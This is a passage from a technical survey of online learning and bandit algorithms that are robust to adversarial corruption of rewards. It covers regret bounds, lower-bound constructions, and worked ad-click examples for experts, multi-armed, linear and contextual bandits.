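and describes this as the first theoretical evidence that Hedge is more robust than follow-the-leader. The argument is easiest to follow for a version of Hedge that adapts its learning rate to how much the losses vary across actions. Let Q be the expected number of rounds in which the learner doesn't pick i*. When the learner puts nearly all its probability on one action, the losses it might suffer hardly vary, and as a result its regret is at most 4√(Q ln K) plus a small term. The self-bounding constraint says that regret is at least ΔQ − 2C, so Q is at most (regret + 2C)/Δ. Ignoring the small term,

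regret ≤ 4√((regret + 2C) · ln K/Δ)

If the regret is larger than 2C, the right side is at most 4√(2 · regret · ln K/Δ), so the regret is at most 32 ln K/Δ. Otherwise, the right side is at most 8√(C ln K/Δ). Ito shows that the version with a simple decreasing learning rate has a bound of the same order.

An adversary can force this much regret, so the square-root bound is tight for experts. Ito's adversary reduces the gap from Δ to a smaller value s for as long as the learner needs to find the best action at that gap. If it hid the gap completely, wrong choices would add no regret on the corrupted losses, and if it left the gap at Δ, the learner would soon find the best action.

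That takes about log K/s² rounds, and the learner loses about s in each, for a total of log K/s. A smaller s causes more regret but makes the attack longer. Each round costs the adversary at most Δ in corruption, so the budget lasts for C/Δ rounds. Setting this equal to log K/s² gives

s = √(Δ log K/C)

and the regret log K/s becomes √(C log K/Δ). The best action stays the best throughout, so later rounds can't produce negative regret that would cancel the loss.

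With ten actions, a gap of 0.1 and C = 1,000, the adversary can show a gap of about 0.015 for 10,000 rounds, using a total corruption of about 850. If the learner can't tell the actions apart and picks them equally often, nine choices in ten are wrong. Its clean regret, measured at the true gap, is then about 900, which is close to C. Its corrupted regret, measured at the gap the adversary shows, is only about 137, which is close to √(C log K/Δ) ≈ 152.

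This calculation assumes that C is at least (log K)/Δ and at most ΔT. If C is smaller, the adversary causes no more regret than the random losses alone. If C is larger, the adversary can keep the gap small for the whole game, and the regret reaches the adversarial rate √(T log K).

Ito's upper bound for experts is stronger than the one by Amir and colleagues. It implies their bound, which limits corrupted regret only to order log K/Δ + C.

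### For bandits, a logarithm is missing

The same attack works on bandits, where finding the best of K arms at a gap of s takes about K/s² rounds because the learner sees only one reward at a time. Ito's lower bound for any bandit algorithm is of order

K/Δ + √(CK/Δ)

or √(KT) if that is smaller. The matching upper bound for Tsallis-INF, with all gaps equal to Δ, has K log T/Δ in place of K/Δ in both terms.

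The first term has no logarithm because Ito's bound covers every algorithm, whereas the log T in the Lai–Robbins bound applies only to learners that do reasonably well on every problem. Ito conjectures that a similar restriction would add a logarithm to the corruption term too, which would make the Tsallis-INF bound optimal up to a constant.

Masoudian and Seldin tightened the upper bound by replacing the log T inside the square root with roughly log(ΔT/C) when all gaps are equal. With ten ads, gaps of 0.1, a million visitors and C = 1,000, the lower bound's corruption term is 316, ignoring constants. The corresponding term is larger by a factor of √(ln T), or about 3.7, in the original upper bound and by a factor of about 2.1 in the improved one. The remaining factor disappears once C reaches the order of ΔT, but it still grows with T for smaller budgets such as C = √T.

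No later result appears to close this gap. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026), from November of that year, proves a lower bound of

(1/16) · min{√T, √(C/Δ)}

which again has no logarithm. It holds for every C of at least 1/Δ and every T of at least 1/Δ², and the adversary again leaves the best action unchanged.

For both experts and bandits, the upper bounds have the form R + √(CR), where R is the regret bound without corruption. Ito lists bounds of this form for two more problems, one where the learner picks several arms at once and one where each choice also reveals the losses of some other arms. All the algorithms Ito lists for these problems use FTRL with decreasing learning rates. Ito leaves open which other algorithms have such bounds, though the C/Δ lower bound of Amir and colleagues rules out at least their version of mirror descent.

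### Naming the best arm at the end

In best-arm identification, the learner plays n rounds, then names one arm, and is judged only by the probability that this arm is wrong. In *Best of both worlds: Stochastic & adversarial best-arm identification*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2018) asked whether one learner can be optimal at this task for both random and adversarial rewards. The right answer is the arm with the highest mean when rewards are random, and the arm with the highest total over the n rounds when an adversary fixes the rewards in advance. Corrupted rewards count toward that total, so the task differs from finding the arm that was best before corruption.

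Against an adversary, choosing arms uniformly at random is already the best strategy, up to constants in the exponent. Its error probability is at most

K exp(−3n/(28H)), with H = K/g²

where g is the difference between the two highest totals, divided by n. H is a measure of difficulty, and the learner needs a number of rounds proportional to it. On random rewards, a learner can do much better by dropping bad arms early and spending its remaining rounds on the close contenders. Rank the arms from best to worst and write g_k for the gap of the arm ranked k, so that g_2 is the smallest gap. Methods such as Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving then replace H, up to a factor of log K, with the largest value of k/g_k².

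Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that a learner that must also withstand adversaries can't always match this. Its difficulty is instead governed by

(1/g_2) · max_k (k/g_k)

which lies between the other two measures. The next table compares all three for 50 arms whose smallest gap is 0.002.

| Gaps of the 50 arms | Random rewards only | Both worlds | Uniform play |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 0.002 | 12.5 million | 12.5 million | 12.5 million |
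| Growing in proportion to rank, up to 0.1 | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | 12.5 million |
| Growing like the square root of rank, up to 0.01 | 0.5 million | 2.5 million | 12.5 million |

Protection against adversaries doesn't change the order of the difficulty in the first two rows, but in the third it raises the difficulty by a factor of √(K/2), which is 5 here.

The proof again relies on an arm that the learner rarely tries. In the first of two worlds, all rewards are random and arm b is slightly better than arm 1. In the second, b starts out clearly worse and later behaves exactly as in the first world. The bad phase is short, but it leaves b's total reward just below arm 1's, so arm 1 is now the right answer. The learner can distinguish the two worlds only by playing b during the bad phase, which it rarely does because it is also trying many other arms at that stage. If it is extremely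 reliable in the first world, it must therefore make mistakes in the second, where the theorem shows that its probability of error is at least 1/16.

The constants in this theorem are so large that Sequential Halving's guarantee is strong enough to produce the conflict only with billions of arms. The theorem therefore describes how difficulty grows with K but has little bearing on a test of 50 ads.

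Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also designed an algorithm, P1, that matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors on random rewards. In every round, it ranks the arms by their importance-weighted totals and plays the arm ranked r with probability proportional to 1/r. With 50 arms, it plays the top-ranked arm with probability about 22% and the last with probability about 0.4%, compared with 2% each under uniform play. Each arm's probability is always at least 1/(1 + ln K) times its probability under uniform play, so P1's guarantee against adversaries is worse than uniform play's only by a factor of about log K in the exponent. P1 has no parameters to set and can be run without knowing n.

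The 2026 version of the paper adds machine-checked proofs of the main theorems, written for the proof checker Lean.

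## Adversaries that see the chosen action

BARBAR, the layered race and Tsallis-INF all depend on the adversary fixing its changes before the learner draws an arm. A strong adversary, such as someone who edits a site's click log, waits for the draw. It gains nothing by changing the rewards of arms that the learner didn't play, so papers on this model count only changes to the played arm:

C = Σ_t |Y_{I_t,t} − X_{I_t,t}|

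In the earlier five-round table, this total is 1 instead of 2.9. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that it can never exceed the total that uses the largest change to any arm. But a strong adversary can do far more damage with the same C.

Suppose a site shows a new ad to a random 1 in 100 of its next 10,000 visitors and the old ad to the rest. Visitors click the new ad with probability 0.6 and the old one with probability 0.5. The site compares the ads by their importance-weighted losses, so each visitor who sees the new ad and doesn't click adds 1/0.01 = 100 to the new ad's total loss. A saboteur can erase 50 clicks.

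| Saboteur | New ad's clicks erased from the log | Estimated loss, new ad | Estimated loss, old ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Weak, C = 50 | 0.5 on average | 4,050 | 5,000 |
| Strong, C = 50 | 50 | 9,000 | 5,000 |

The weak saboteur wastes nearly all its budget on visitors who see the old ad. The strong one erases 50 of the roughly 60 clicks on the new ad. Each erased click counts 100 times, so the site rejects the better ad.

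Subsampling fails for the same reason. In the algorithm with a fast and a slow copy, the slow copy encounters little corruption because it plays in a random 1/C of the rounds. But once an attack has made the fast copy drop the best ad, only the slow copy can still display it. A strong adversary can then use the rest of its budget to corrupt only those displays.

The square-root bound on corrupted regret also fails. Ito notes that when the corruption depends on the draw, a learner's expected loss no longer equals the probability-weighted average of the arms' losses. For example, suppose that every arm always gives a reward of 1 and the adversary sets the drawn arm's reward to 0. After C rounds the learner's total reward is 0, while some arm's is at least (1 − 1/K)C, so the corrupted regret is of order C.

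### Known budget: every arm adds its own C

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that regret of order KC is unavoidable against a strong adversary. In their example, one of K arms always gives a reward of ε and the others always give 0. Whenever the learner plays the good arm, the adversary changes the reward to 0, which uses ε of its budget C. The adversary can therefore make the good arm look like the others for C/ε plays.

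Until then the learner sees only zeros. After (K/2) · C/ε rounds, at least half the arms have been played at most C/ε times, and the good arm may be any of these. If it is, the learner has played worthless arms in at least (K/2 − 1) · C/ε rounds and lost ε in each, for a total loss of at least (K/2 − 1)C.

With ten arms, ε = 0.1 and C = 300, the learner plays for 15,000 rounds without finding the good arm and loses at least 1,200. A weak adversary with the same budget could hide the good arm for only 3,000 rounds, so the learner would lose at most 300.

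Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues had already proved a bound of the same order in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020). Their proof uses an example that amounts to K separate arms, and the bound holds even when the learner is given C.

Elimination with widened intervals achieves this rate without any changes, because the extra width of C/n is enough whether or not the adversary saw the draws. Wang and colleagues prove regret of order

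Σ log T/Δ_i + KC

and of order √(KT log T) + KC whatever the gaps are. CBARBAR avoids the factor K against weak adversaries, but no algorithm can avoid it against strong ones.

Wang and colleagues argue that a strong adversary makes randomization useless as a defense. That is true of random draws alone, but a learner that faces adversarial rewards has to randomize anyway, and it can correct its estimates. Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, do this for rewards that one adversary fixes in advance and a strong attacker then alters. Their algorithm, ExpRb, is a version of Exp3 that works with rewards and adds a bonus δ to some observations before dividing by the probability. It keeps a record q_i of the lowest probability at which it has played arm i, and pays a bonus only when the current probability p_i is lower:

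δ = min{C(1 − p_i/q_i), 1}

The record then falls to p_i, or to (1 − 1/C)q_i if that is higher.

If δ is below 1, it adds δ/p_i = C(1/p_i − 1/q_i) to the arm's estimated total. These bonuses telescope, so they total C(1/p − 1) by the time the record has fallen from 1 to p. An attacker can have removed at most C/p, so the shortfall is at most C. If the bonus is capped at 1, it covers the largest possible change in that round.

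The bonuses raise the estimate of a rarely played arm a lot but cost the learner little. When C is 50 and the record falls from 0.1 to 0.01, they add at least 4,500 to the arm's estimated total. The bonuses themselves, before the division by p_i, come to at most 50 · ln 10 ≈ 115, and only this sum enters the regret bound. Over all arms and all rounds the sum is of order KC log T, so the regret of ExpRb is of order

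√(KT log K) + KC log T

### The price of not knowing the budget

Tsallis-INF has clean regret of order C + Σ log T/Δ_i against weak adversaries without knowing C, but no algorithm can do the same against strong adversaries. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that if a learner's regret without corruption is at most R, a strong adversary with a budget of 2R can make the learner's regret proportional to T.

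As in the attacks on UCB, the attacker makes the better arm look worse. Suppose ads A and B have click probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, there are a million visitors, and the learner guarantees regret of at most √(2T) ≈ 1,414 on any two ads without corruption. Whenever a visitor clicks A, the attacker erases the click with probability one third, which lowers A's apparent click probability to 0.4. B now looks better by 0.1, so the learner's guarantee implies that it shows A at most 14,140 times on average. The attacker erases an average of 0.2 clicks per display of A, or at most about 2,830 in total. On average, at least about 986,000 visitors see B, and the learner loses at least about 98,600 clicks.

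A learner that does better on clean data stops choosing A sooner, so the attack needs less corruption. Liu and Shroff found that if the learner's regret is logarithmic, the corruption needed is logarithmic too. Yang and colleagues show that a corruption budget slightly above √T makes the regret of Exp3 nearly linear. Wang and colleagues prove a tradeoff for algorithms that don't know C. If such an algorithm has a regret bound of order T^α + C^β, with α at least 1/2 and below 1, then β must be at least 1/α. An algorithm with the usual √T rate therefore can't have a bound that grows more slowly than C².

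The operator can still choose how much corruption to withstand. He et al. do this for linear bandits by using a fixed guess for C, and the same approach works with widened intervals. If a limit L replaces C, the regret is of order √(KT log T) + KL for every C up to L, but there is no useful guarantee when C exceeds L. Here are the bounds for ten ads and a million visitors, without constants and logarithms.

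| Limit L | Regret bound for every C up to L |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,162 |
| 316 | 6,322 |
| 1,000 | 13,162 |
| 3,000 | 33,162 |

A limit of √(T/K), which is 316 here, only doubles the worst-case rate. It increases regret by a larger factor when the gaps are large, because regret without corruption could then be logarithmic.

Wang and colleagues propose two algorithms for unknown C, both more elaborate. The first runs elimination in phases that double in length. It caps the assumed corruption budget at first, then halves it in each subsequent phase. Late phases may eliminate the best arm, but an arm nearly as good survives, and the regret is of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors.

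The second algorithm runs copies with limits of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and uses another bandit algorithm to choose among them. Its pseudo-regret is of order KC√T or √(KC) · T^(2/3), depending on which bandit algorithm makes the choice.

A fixed limit has better guarantees than either. At C = 300, the KC² term is 900,000, while a fixed limit of 316 gives a bound of about 6,300. The T^(2/3) bound covers larger budgets, up to about T^(2/3)/K, or 1,000 in this example. An operator who sets the limit to 1,000 covers the same range with a bound of 13,162, whereas the T^(2/3) bound is 31,600 at C = 1 and a million at C = 1,000.

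### Linear bandits: less weight on unfamiliar directions

In a linear bandit, each action is a vector x of d numbers, such as an ad's features, and its mean reward is θ·x for an unknown vector θ. The learner can therefore learn about many actions from one observation. A bandit with K separate arms is the special case in which d = K and each action has its own coordinate.

OFUL, the linear counterpart of UCB, estimates θ by regression and plays the action with the highest value of θ̂·x + βu(x), where θ̂ is the estimate. The quantity u(x) measures how poorly the past actions x_s have explored the direction of x:

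u(x) = √(xᵀM⁻¹x), with M = λI + Σ_s x_s x_sᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps M invertible. Without corruption, β of order √d is enough, up to logarithmic factors.

Corruption of size c in a round with action x can add up to |c| · u(x) to the estimation error that β has to cover. In an unexplored direction u(x) is a constant, so the simple remedy is to increase β by order C. This widens the bonus in every direction, including well-explored ones, and adds a term of order C√T to the regret. With separate arms, u is about 1/√k after k plays of an arm, so increasing β by C widens the arm's interval by about C/√k, although C/k would be enough. At k = 10,000 and C = 300, the interval widens by 3, when 0.03 would be enough.

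He and colleagues leave β at order √d and change the regression. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, gives the observation in round s the weight

w_s = min{1, α/u(x_s)}, with α = √d/C

and chooses θ̂ to minimize λ|θ|² + Σ_s w_s(θ·x_s − Y_s)², where Y_s is the observed reward. The matrix M uses the same weights. A corrupted observation now adds at most w_s · |c_s| · u(x_s) ≤ α|c_s| to the error. The whole budget adds at most αC = √d, which is no more than the allowance for ordinary noise.

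The lower weights also slow down learning, and this is where the regret of order dC comes from. The regret is at most about 2β times the sum of u(x_s) over all rounds. The rounds with full weight contribute at most order √(dT) to that sum, so multiplying by β gives d√T. In every other round w_s · u(x_s) equals α, which means that

u(x_s) = w_s · u(x_s)²/α

A standard lemma bounds the sum of w_s · u(x_s)² by order d log T. Ignoring the logarithm, these rounds contribute at most d/α = C√d to the sum, and multiplying by β gives dC. The total regret is of order

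d√T + dC

up to logarithms. Both terms match known lower bounds, the second of which is the one by Bogunovic and colleagues. With separate arms, the weights reproduce the widened intervals: early on, the uncertainty βu after k plays of an arm is of order C/k.

CW-OFUL also works when the set of available actions changes from round to round, as when a site's choice of ads depends on the visitor. The elimination algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues works only with a fixed, finite set, and its corruption term is larger by a factor of √d.

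The bound dC isn't always the best possible. If the corruption is at most ε in every round, C can be as large as εT and the bound becomes dεT, while specialized methods achieve √d · εT. He et al. leave open whether one algorithm can be optimal both when the total corruption is limited and when the corruption per round is limited.

An unknown budget C is less of a problem when the available actions vary enough. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that the regret of a greedy learner, which always plays the action with the highest estimated reward, then grows only linearly with C, even if the learner doesn't know C. The variety makes the learner explore every direction, so an attacker has no neglected arm to disguise.

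### Clean rewards that are themselves adversarial

CW-OFUL assumes that θ never changes. In an adversarial linear bandit, an adversary chooses a new vector θ_t in every round, possibly in response to the learner's past actions. The learner then has to randomize and use importance-weighted estimates, which a strong attacker can exploit. The attacker's changes can't count as part of θ_t, because they depend on the action drawn and may not be linear in it.

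The best earlier bound for this problem, from 2024, was √(d³T) + dC. In October 2026, Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, reduced it to

√(dT log K) + dC

up to logarithms, for a fixed set of K actions and a known budget. The bound holds with high probability for regret on the clean rewards. According to Di and Gu, the language models Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the core algorithm and the main proof strategy and worked out the derivations, which the two authors audited.

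The algorithm, CRW-FTRL, gives each action i a radius r_i that never decreases. It scales its estimates so that one unit of corruption changes the estimated reward of action i by at most 3r_i, whichever action the learner drew. Over the whole game, the attacker can therefore lower the action's total estimated reward by at most 3C times the final value of r_i. The FTRL penalty includes a bonus proportional to r_i that cancels this amount.

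As in ExpRb, the bonuses must add little to the learner's regret. CRW-FTRL chooses the radii together with the playing probabilities, so that a radius grows only when the learner rarely plays the action. The bonuses then add regret of order dC log(dT) due to corruption. With separate arms, r_i is roughly 1 divided by the lowest probability arm i has had so far, so the algorithm tracks nearly the same quantity as ExpRb.

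For a general bounded set of actions, Di and Gu run the algorithm on a fine grid, which gives regret of order d√T + dC. Together with earlier results, this means that random and adversarial rewards have the same minimax rates in linear bandits with a fixed action set, up to logarithms:

| Clean rewards | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Random, θ fixed | d√T + √d · C | d√T + dC |
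| Adversarial, θ_t changes | d√T + √d · C | d√T + dC |

These rates are for the hardest instances. If rewards are random and every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least Δ, CW-OFUL has regret of order d²/Δ + dC, up to factors logarithmic in T.

The constants in the new bound are large. With d = 10, 1,000 actions and a failure probability of 1%, the bound on regret over a million rounds without corruption is about 1.97 million, close to the maximum possible regret of 2 million. Over 100 million rounds, the bound is about 24 million, out of a possible 200 million, plus about 1,400 for each unit of corruption.

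The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, so the grid isn't practical in high dimensions. Di and Gu leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate and what the best rate is when C is unknown.

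## Linear bandits, contextual bandits and Markov decision processes

An observation in a linear bandit also gives information about actions the learner didn't play. Against a weak adversary, which fixes its changes before the learner draws an action, this information can make regret on clean data far lower than the usual rate of log T divided by the smallest gap Δ_min. The effect of corruption still depends on the gaps.

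Here each action a is one of K vectors with d entries and has mean loss θ·a. A single action a* has the lowest mean loss. In round t the adversary adds a vector c_t to θ. The largest value of |c_t·a| over all actions, summed over rounds, is at most the adversary's budget C. Losses lie between −1 and 1.

### What it costs to find the best action

Suppose a gambler places one of three bets in each round. Two of them back opposite sides of the same match, so a loss on one is always an equal gain on the other. The bets are the vectors (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and with θ = (Δ/2, 1/2) their mean losses are −Δ/2, Δ/2 and 1/2. The best bet beats its opposite by only Δ, so telling the two apart in an ordinary bandit would incur a lot of regret. Here every play of the best bet also reveals how its opposite would have done, so the gambler incurs regret only by trying the third bet.

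The information cost c* puts a number on this. Choose how often to play each action, n_a, and let H = Σ n_a a aᵀ. If each observation has variance 1, the estimated loss of action a has variance aᵀH⁻¹a. Then

c* = the smallest Σ_a n_a Δ_a for which aᵀH⁻¹a ≤ Δ_a²/2 for every a ≠ a*

Plays of a* add no regret because their gap is 0. In the example, these plays satisfy the condition for the opposite bet. The third bet has a gap of (1 + Δ)/2, and n₃ must be at least 8/(1 + Δ)², so c* = 4/(1 + Δ). At Δ = 0.001, c* is about 4, while 1/Δ_min is 1,000.

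Lattimore and Szepesvári showed in 2017 that regret of order c* log T is unavoidable for any learner whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on all instances. They also found that UCB-style learners and Thompson sampling can be arbitrarily far from this rate, because the way to gain information with the least regret can be to play a clearly bad action. Take three ads with vectors (1, 0), (1 − ε, 2ε) and (0, 1), whose mean rewards are 1, 1 − ε and 0. Comparing the first two requires knowledge of the second coordinate of the unknown parameter vector. Showing the third ad measures this coordinate directly, with regret of at most 8 log T. A UCB-style learner stops showing that ad too early because its reward is clearly low, and then learns about the coordinate from the second ad, with regret of order log T/ε.

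### Tests and restarts

Learners designed to reach c* usually estimate the gaps, compute the ideal n_a and play to match them exactly, so an adversary can predict them. Lee, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Near Instance-Optimality and Minimax-Optimality in Stochastic and Adversarial Linear Bandits Simultaneously*, use random draws instead. Their first algorithm works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. With ĝ_a for the estimated gap from the previous block, it chooses probabilities p_a that minimize Σ p_a ĝ_a subject to

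aᵀS⁻¹a ≤ tĝ_a²/β + 4d for every action a

Here S = Σ p_a a aᵀ, and β is 2¹⁵ times a logarithm. The constraint allows noisy estimates for actions much worse than the best one but requires accurate estimates for actions nearly as good. At the end of the block, the algorithm combines its importance-weighted estimates with a robust average that limits the influence of extreme values.

Corruption of C_m in a block of 2^m rounds shifts the estimates by at most order C_m/2^m, and its effect fades in later blocks, much as in BARBAR. With high probability, the clean regret is of order c* log²T + C for large T, and of order d√T + C up to logarithms for every T. The learner doesn't need to know C. An earlier algorithm by Li and colleagues (2019) had a corruption term of order d^2.5 · C log T/Δ_min, but it allowed corruption that isn't linear in the action.

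The constant 2¹⁵ greatly delays the benefit. For the three bets, with a million rounds and a failure probability of 1%, even a gap of 1 would add only about 1.6 to an allowance of 4d = 8.

This algorithm has no useful guarantee when the losses are fully adversarial. Lee and colleagues add one with a second algorithm:

1. Run an adversarial linear bandit algorithm for at least L rounds, and continue until the learner has clearly done better than every action except one. Call that action the leader and the current round t₀.
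2. From then on, play the leader with probability at least 1/2. Otherwise draw an action as in the first algorithm, using the gaps estimated in stage 1.
3. Return to stage 1 with L = 2t₀ if any gap estimate leaves the range from 0.39 to 1.81 times its stage-1 value, or if the learner has lost too much to the leader since t₀. "Too much" means order √(dt₀), up to logarithms.

Here a failed test only causes a restart, whereas SAO, the first best-of-both-worlds algorithm for ordinary bandits, permanently stops treating the rewards as random after one failure. The regret between two restarts is of order √(dt₀), however long stage 2 lasts. L at least doubles with each restart, so the total adversarial regret is of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors.

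Doubling L also limits the harm from a short burst of corruption. Lee and colleagues prove that restarts stop once √(dL), including logarithmic factors, exceeds about 30C. The regret up to that point is of the same order as √(dL), and so of order C, unless small gaps alone already cause more regret. The clean regret is of order d log²T/Δ_min + C under corruption and c* log²T without it. Lee and colleagues extend Auer and Chiang's theorem to show that the second logarithm is unavoidable for any learner with sublinear adversarial regret in nearly every run.

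### An FTRL algorithm that reaches c*

Lee and colleagues asked whether a simple FTRL learner could replace the tests. Earlier FTRL algorithms for linear bandits had regret that scaled with 1/Δ_min. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, by Zhao and Tan, reduced this factor to c* with an algorithm called IA-FTRL, which uses no tests or restarts but is not simple.

IA-FTRL first computes probabilities q with the entropy penalty of Exp3. It then solves a second optimization problem to decide how to explore. It picks the probabilities p with the lowest expected estimated gap, moving at most order √(d log K/t) of the probability mass away from q. The constraints again require less accuracy for actions with large gaps. They also limit the size of each update, which keeps the FTRL step stable in the adversarial case.

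Once the gap estimates are roughly right, the ideal allocation n_a, scaled in proportion to 1/t, satisfies all these constraints. Since p minimizes regret under the constraints, its regret in round t can't be much more than that of the scaled allocation, which is about c*/t. Summed over t, this gives c* log T. The usual analysis would add an FTRL term of order log T/Δ_min. Zhao and Tan avoid this term by showing that the FTRL probability of each bad action typically falls at least as fast as exp(−t^(1/4)), up to constants in the exponent, so that part of the regret is bounded by a constant that doesn't depend on T.

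The corrupted pseudo-regret is of order

c* log K log T + √(C d log K) · Δ_min^(−129/256)

plus a constant that depends on the instance but not on T or C. The adversarial regret is of order √(dT log K). For the three bets with Δ = 0.001 and a million rounds, c* log K log T is about 61, compared with 1,482 for √(dT log K). However, the proven bound multiplies the 61 by a constant of at least 8.7 billion, so at any realistic horizon the adversarial bound is the one that applies.

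### Corruption is priced by gaps

The main term now depends on c*, but the corruption term still contains Δ_min. Zhao and Tan use the three bets to show that √(c*C) can't replace the corruption term. The gambler doesn't know which side of the match is better. As in Ito's lower bound, the adversary shrinks the gap between the two sides instead of hiding it. It reduces the gap to 1/(4√n) for n rounds, which is too small to detect in that time whichever bets the gambler places. The corruption budget lasts about 2C/Δ rounds, so in a long enough game the corrupted regret is of order √(C/Δ), while c* stays close to 4.

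With Δ = 0.001 and C = 1,000, the adversary can keep this up for two million rounds while making the gap appear to be about 0.00018. In this case √(C/Δ) is 1,000, while √(c*C) is 63. The adversary needs at most Δ/2 of corruption per round to hide a gap of Δ, and that amount does not depend on how little regret the gambler could incur while learning from uncorrupted results.

Removing the third bet makes c* exactly 0 and leaves the lower bound unchanged. The gambler then learns the result of both bets in every round, so the problem becomes prediction with two experts, and Ito's lower bound for experts has the same √(C/Δ) term. The exponent in the upper bound, 129/256, is slightly larger than the 1/2 in the lower bound, but at Δ = 0.001 the difference amounts to a factor of only 1.03.

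None of this raises the minimum clean regret, which is already at least of order C. The theorem assumes that C is at least 1/Δ, so √(C/Δ) is at most C.

With infinitely many actions, gaps can be arbitrarily small, which makes a bound with 1/Δ_min useless. Zhao and Tan call an instance sharp if every action's gap is at least a fixed multiple of its distance from the best action. A polygon with a single best corner is sharp, but a disc is not, because an action at a small distance x from the best one has a gap proportional to x². For sharp instances, they extend the definition of c* and prove regret of order dc* log T + √C log C, with an instance-dependent factor on the second term.

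Sharpness can't simply be dropped. Zhao and Tan construct one fixed set of actions in the plane, with one fixed θ, on which every learner can suffer regret of order

min{C^(4/3)/T^(1/3), T^(1/3)}

At C = √T this is C^(2/3). For T = 10¹² and C = 10⁶, it is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √C, and the ratio grows with T. No learner can therefore guarantee regret of order log T + √C on this instance for all T and C. Any change in the direction of θ moves the best action on a disc, whereas with finitely many actions a* is still the best action on the corrupted losses once T exceeds 2C/Δ_min.

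### Turning a worst-case algorithm into a both-worlds one

The self-bounding proof for Tsallis-INF needs a regret bound that shrinks as the learner concentrates on the best arm, whichever arm that is. For each new problem, someone has to find a penalty and learning rates that provide it. Dann, Wei and Zimmert (2023), in *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond*, start from a worst-case algorithm instead and ask only that it cope with missing feedback. If it receives its feedback in round t with probability q_t, its expected regret must be at most the average of

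√(c₁ Σ 1/q_t) + c₂/min q_t

for some constants c₁ and c₂. With full feedback this is the familiar √(c₁T) plus a constant, and if feedback arrives in a quarter of the rounds, the first term doubles. EXP2, an Exp3-style algorithm for linear bandits, meets the condition with c₁ and c₂ of order d log K.

The reduction has two layers. The inner layer takes one action as its candidate for the best. In each round, a two-option FTRL learner either plays the candidate or uses the worst-case algorithm to choose among the other actions. The better the candidate looks, the fewer rounds the worst-case algorithm is used in and the more slowly it learns. The FTRL learner compensates with a bonus equal to the regret allowance above. This gives a self-bounding guarantee only when the candidate is the best action. Otherwise the regret is still of order √(c₁T).

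The outer layer searches for the right candidate. It starts with a random action and counts how often the learner plays each one. If the learner has played another action in at least half the rounds since the candidate last changed, and this period is at least twice as long as the previous one, that action becomes the new candidate and the inner layer restarts.

A wrong candidate can't last long when losses are stochastic. As long as the best action gets less than half the plays, the learner's regret after t rounds is at least Δt/2, where Δ is the smallest gap. The inner layer keeps this regret below about √(c₁t), so t is at most about 4c₁/Δ² and the regret is at most about 2c₁/Δ. Once the best action gets more than half the plays, it becomes the candidate as soon as the period is long enough. Under adversarial losses, each period is at least twice as long as the previous one, so the regret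 over all periods adds up to order √(c₁T).

This generality loosens the bound modestly in the worst case and more on easy instances. Under corruption, the main terms are c₁ log T/Δ + √(c₁C log T/Δ), which depend on the smallest gap Δ but not on the larger gaps or c*. For the three bets, c₁ log T/Δ is about 30,000, far above the adversarial rate of 1,482.

The table lists the guarantees for linear bandits with finitely many actions. It omits constants, terms that don't grow with T or C, and the dependence on K inside the logarithms in Lee and colleagues' bounds.

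| Algorithm | Random losses | Adversarial losses | Corruption term | Regret under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, blocks only | c* log²T | none | C + d√(C/Δ_min), up to logarithms | clean |
| Lee and colleagues, with restarts | c* log²T | √(dT) log T | C, with d log²T/Δ_min as main term | clean |
| Reduction with EXP2 | d log K log T/Δ_min | √(dT log K) | √(Cd log K log T/Δ_min) | corrupted |
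| IA-FTRL | c* log K log T | √(dT log K) | √(Cd log K) · Δ_min^(−129/256) | corrupted |

### Contextual bandits

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees features of the visitor (the context) before it picks an ad. It competes with the best policy, where a policy is a rule that assigns an ad to every context. The reduction applies here too, using EXP4, a version of Exp3 that keeps a weight for each policy. With K ads and N policies, the resulting regret is of order √(KT log N) for adversarial losses and K log N log T/Δ for random ones. Corruption again adds a square-root term.

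Here Δ is the gap in expected reward between the best policy and the second best, and it can be tiny. If the two policies differ for only one visitor in 1,000, and the difference in expected reward for that visitor is 0.1, Δ is 0.0001.

EXP4 is also slow, because it has to update a weight for every policy. If each ad's loss is a linear function of d features, the learner has to consider about (T/(K²d))^(Kd) policies (Kuroki, Rumi and colleagues, 2024, *Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits*). For ten ads, five features and a million visitors, that is about 10¹⁶⁵ policies. The regret bound depends on this number only through its logarithm, which is about 380, so the obstacle is computing time rather than regret.

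Kuroki and colleagues designed algorithms for this linear case that run in time polynomial in d and K. One approach applies the reduction to a different base algorithm. Its adversarial regret is of order dK√L*, up to logarithms, where L* is the total loss of the best policy, and its regret on random losses is of order (dK)²/Δ_min times a power of log T. It has to know the inverse of the contexts' covariance matrix. A simpler algorithm, FTRL with the entropy penalty, estimates that matrix from samples. Its regret on random losses is of order

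(K/Δ_min) · (d + ln T/λ) · ln(KT) · ln T

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Both methods have a corruption term that grows like √C.

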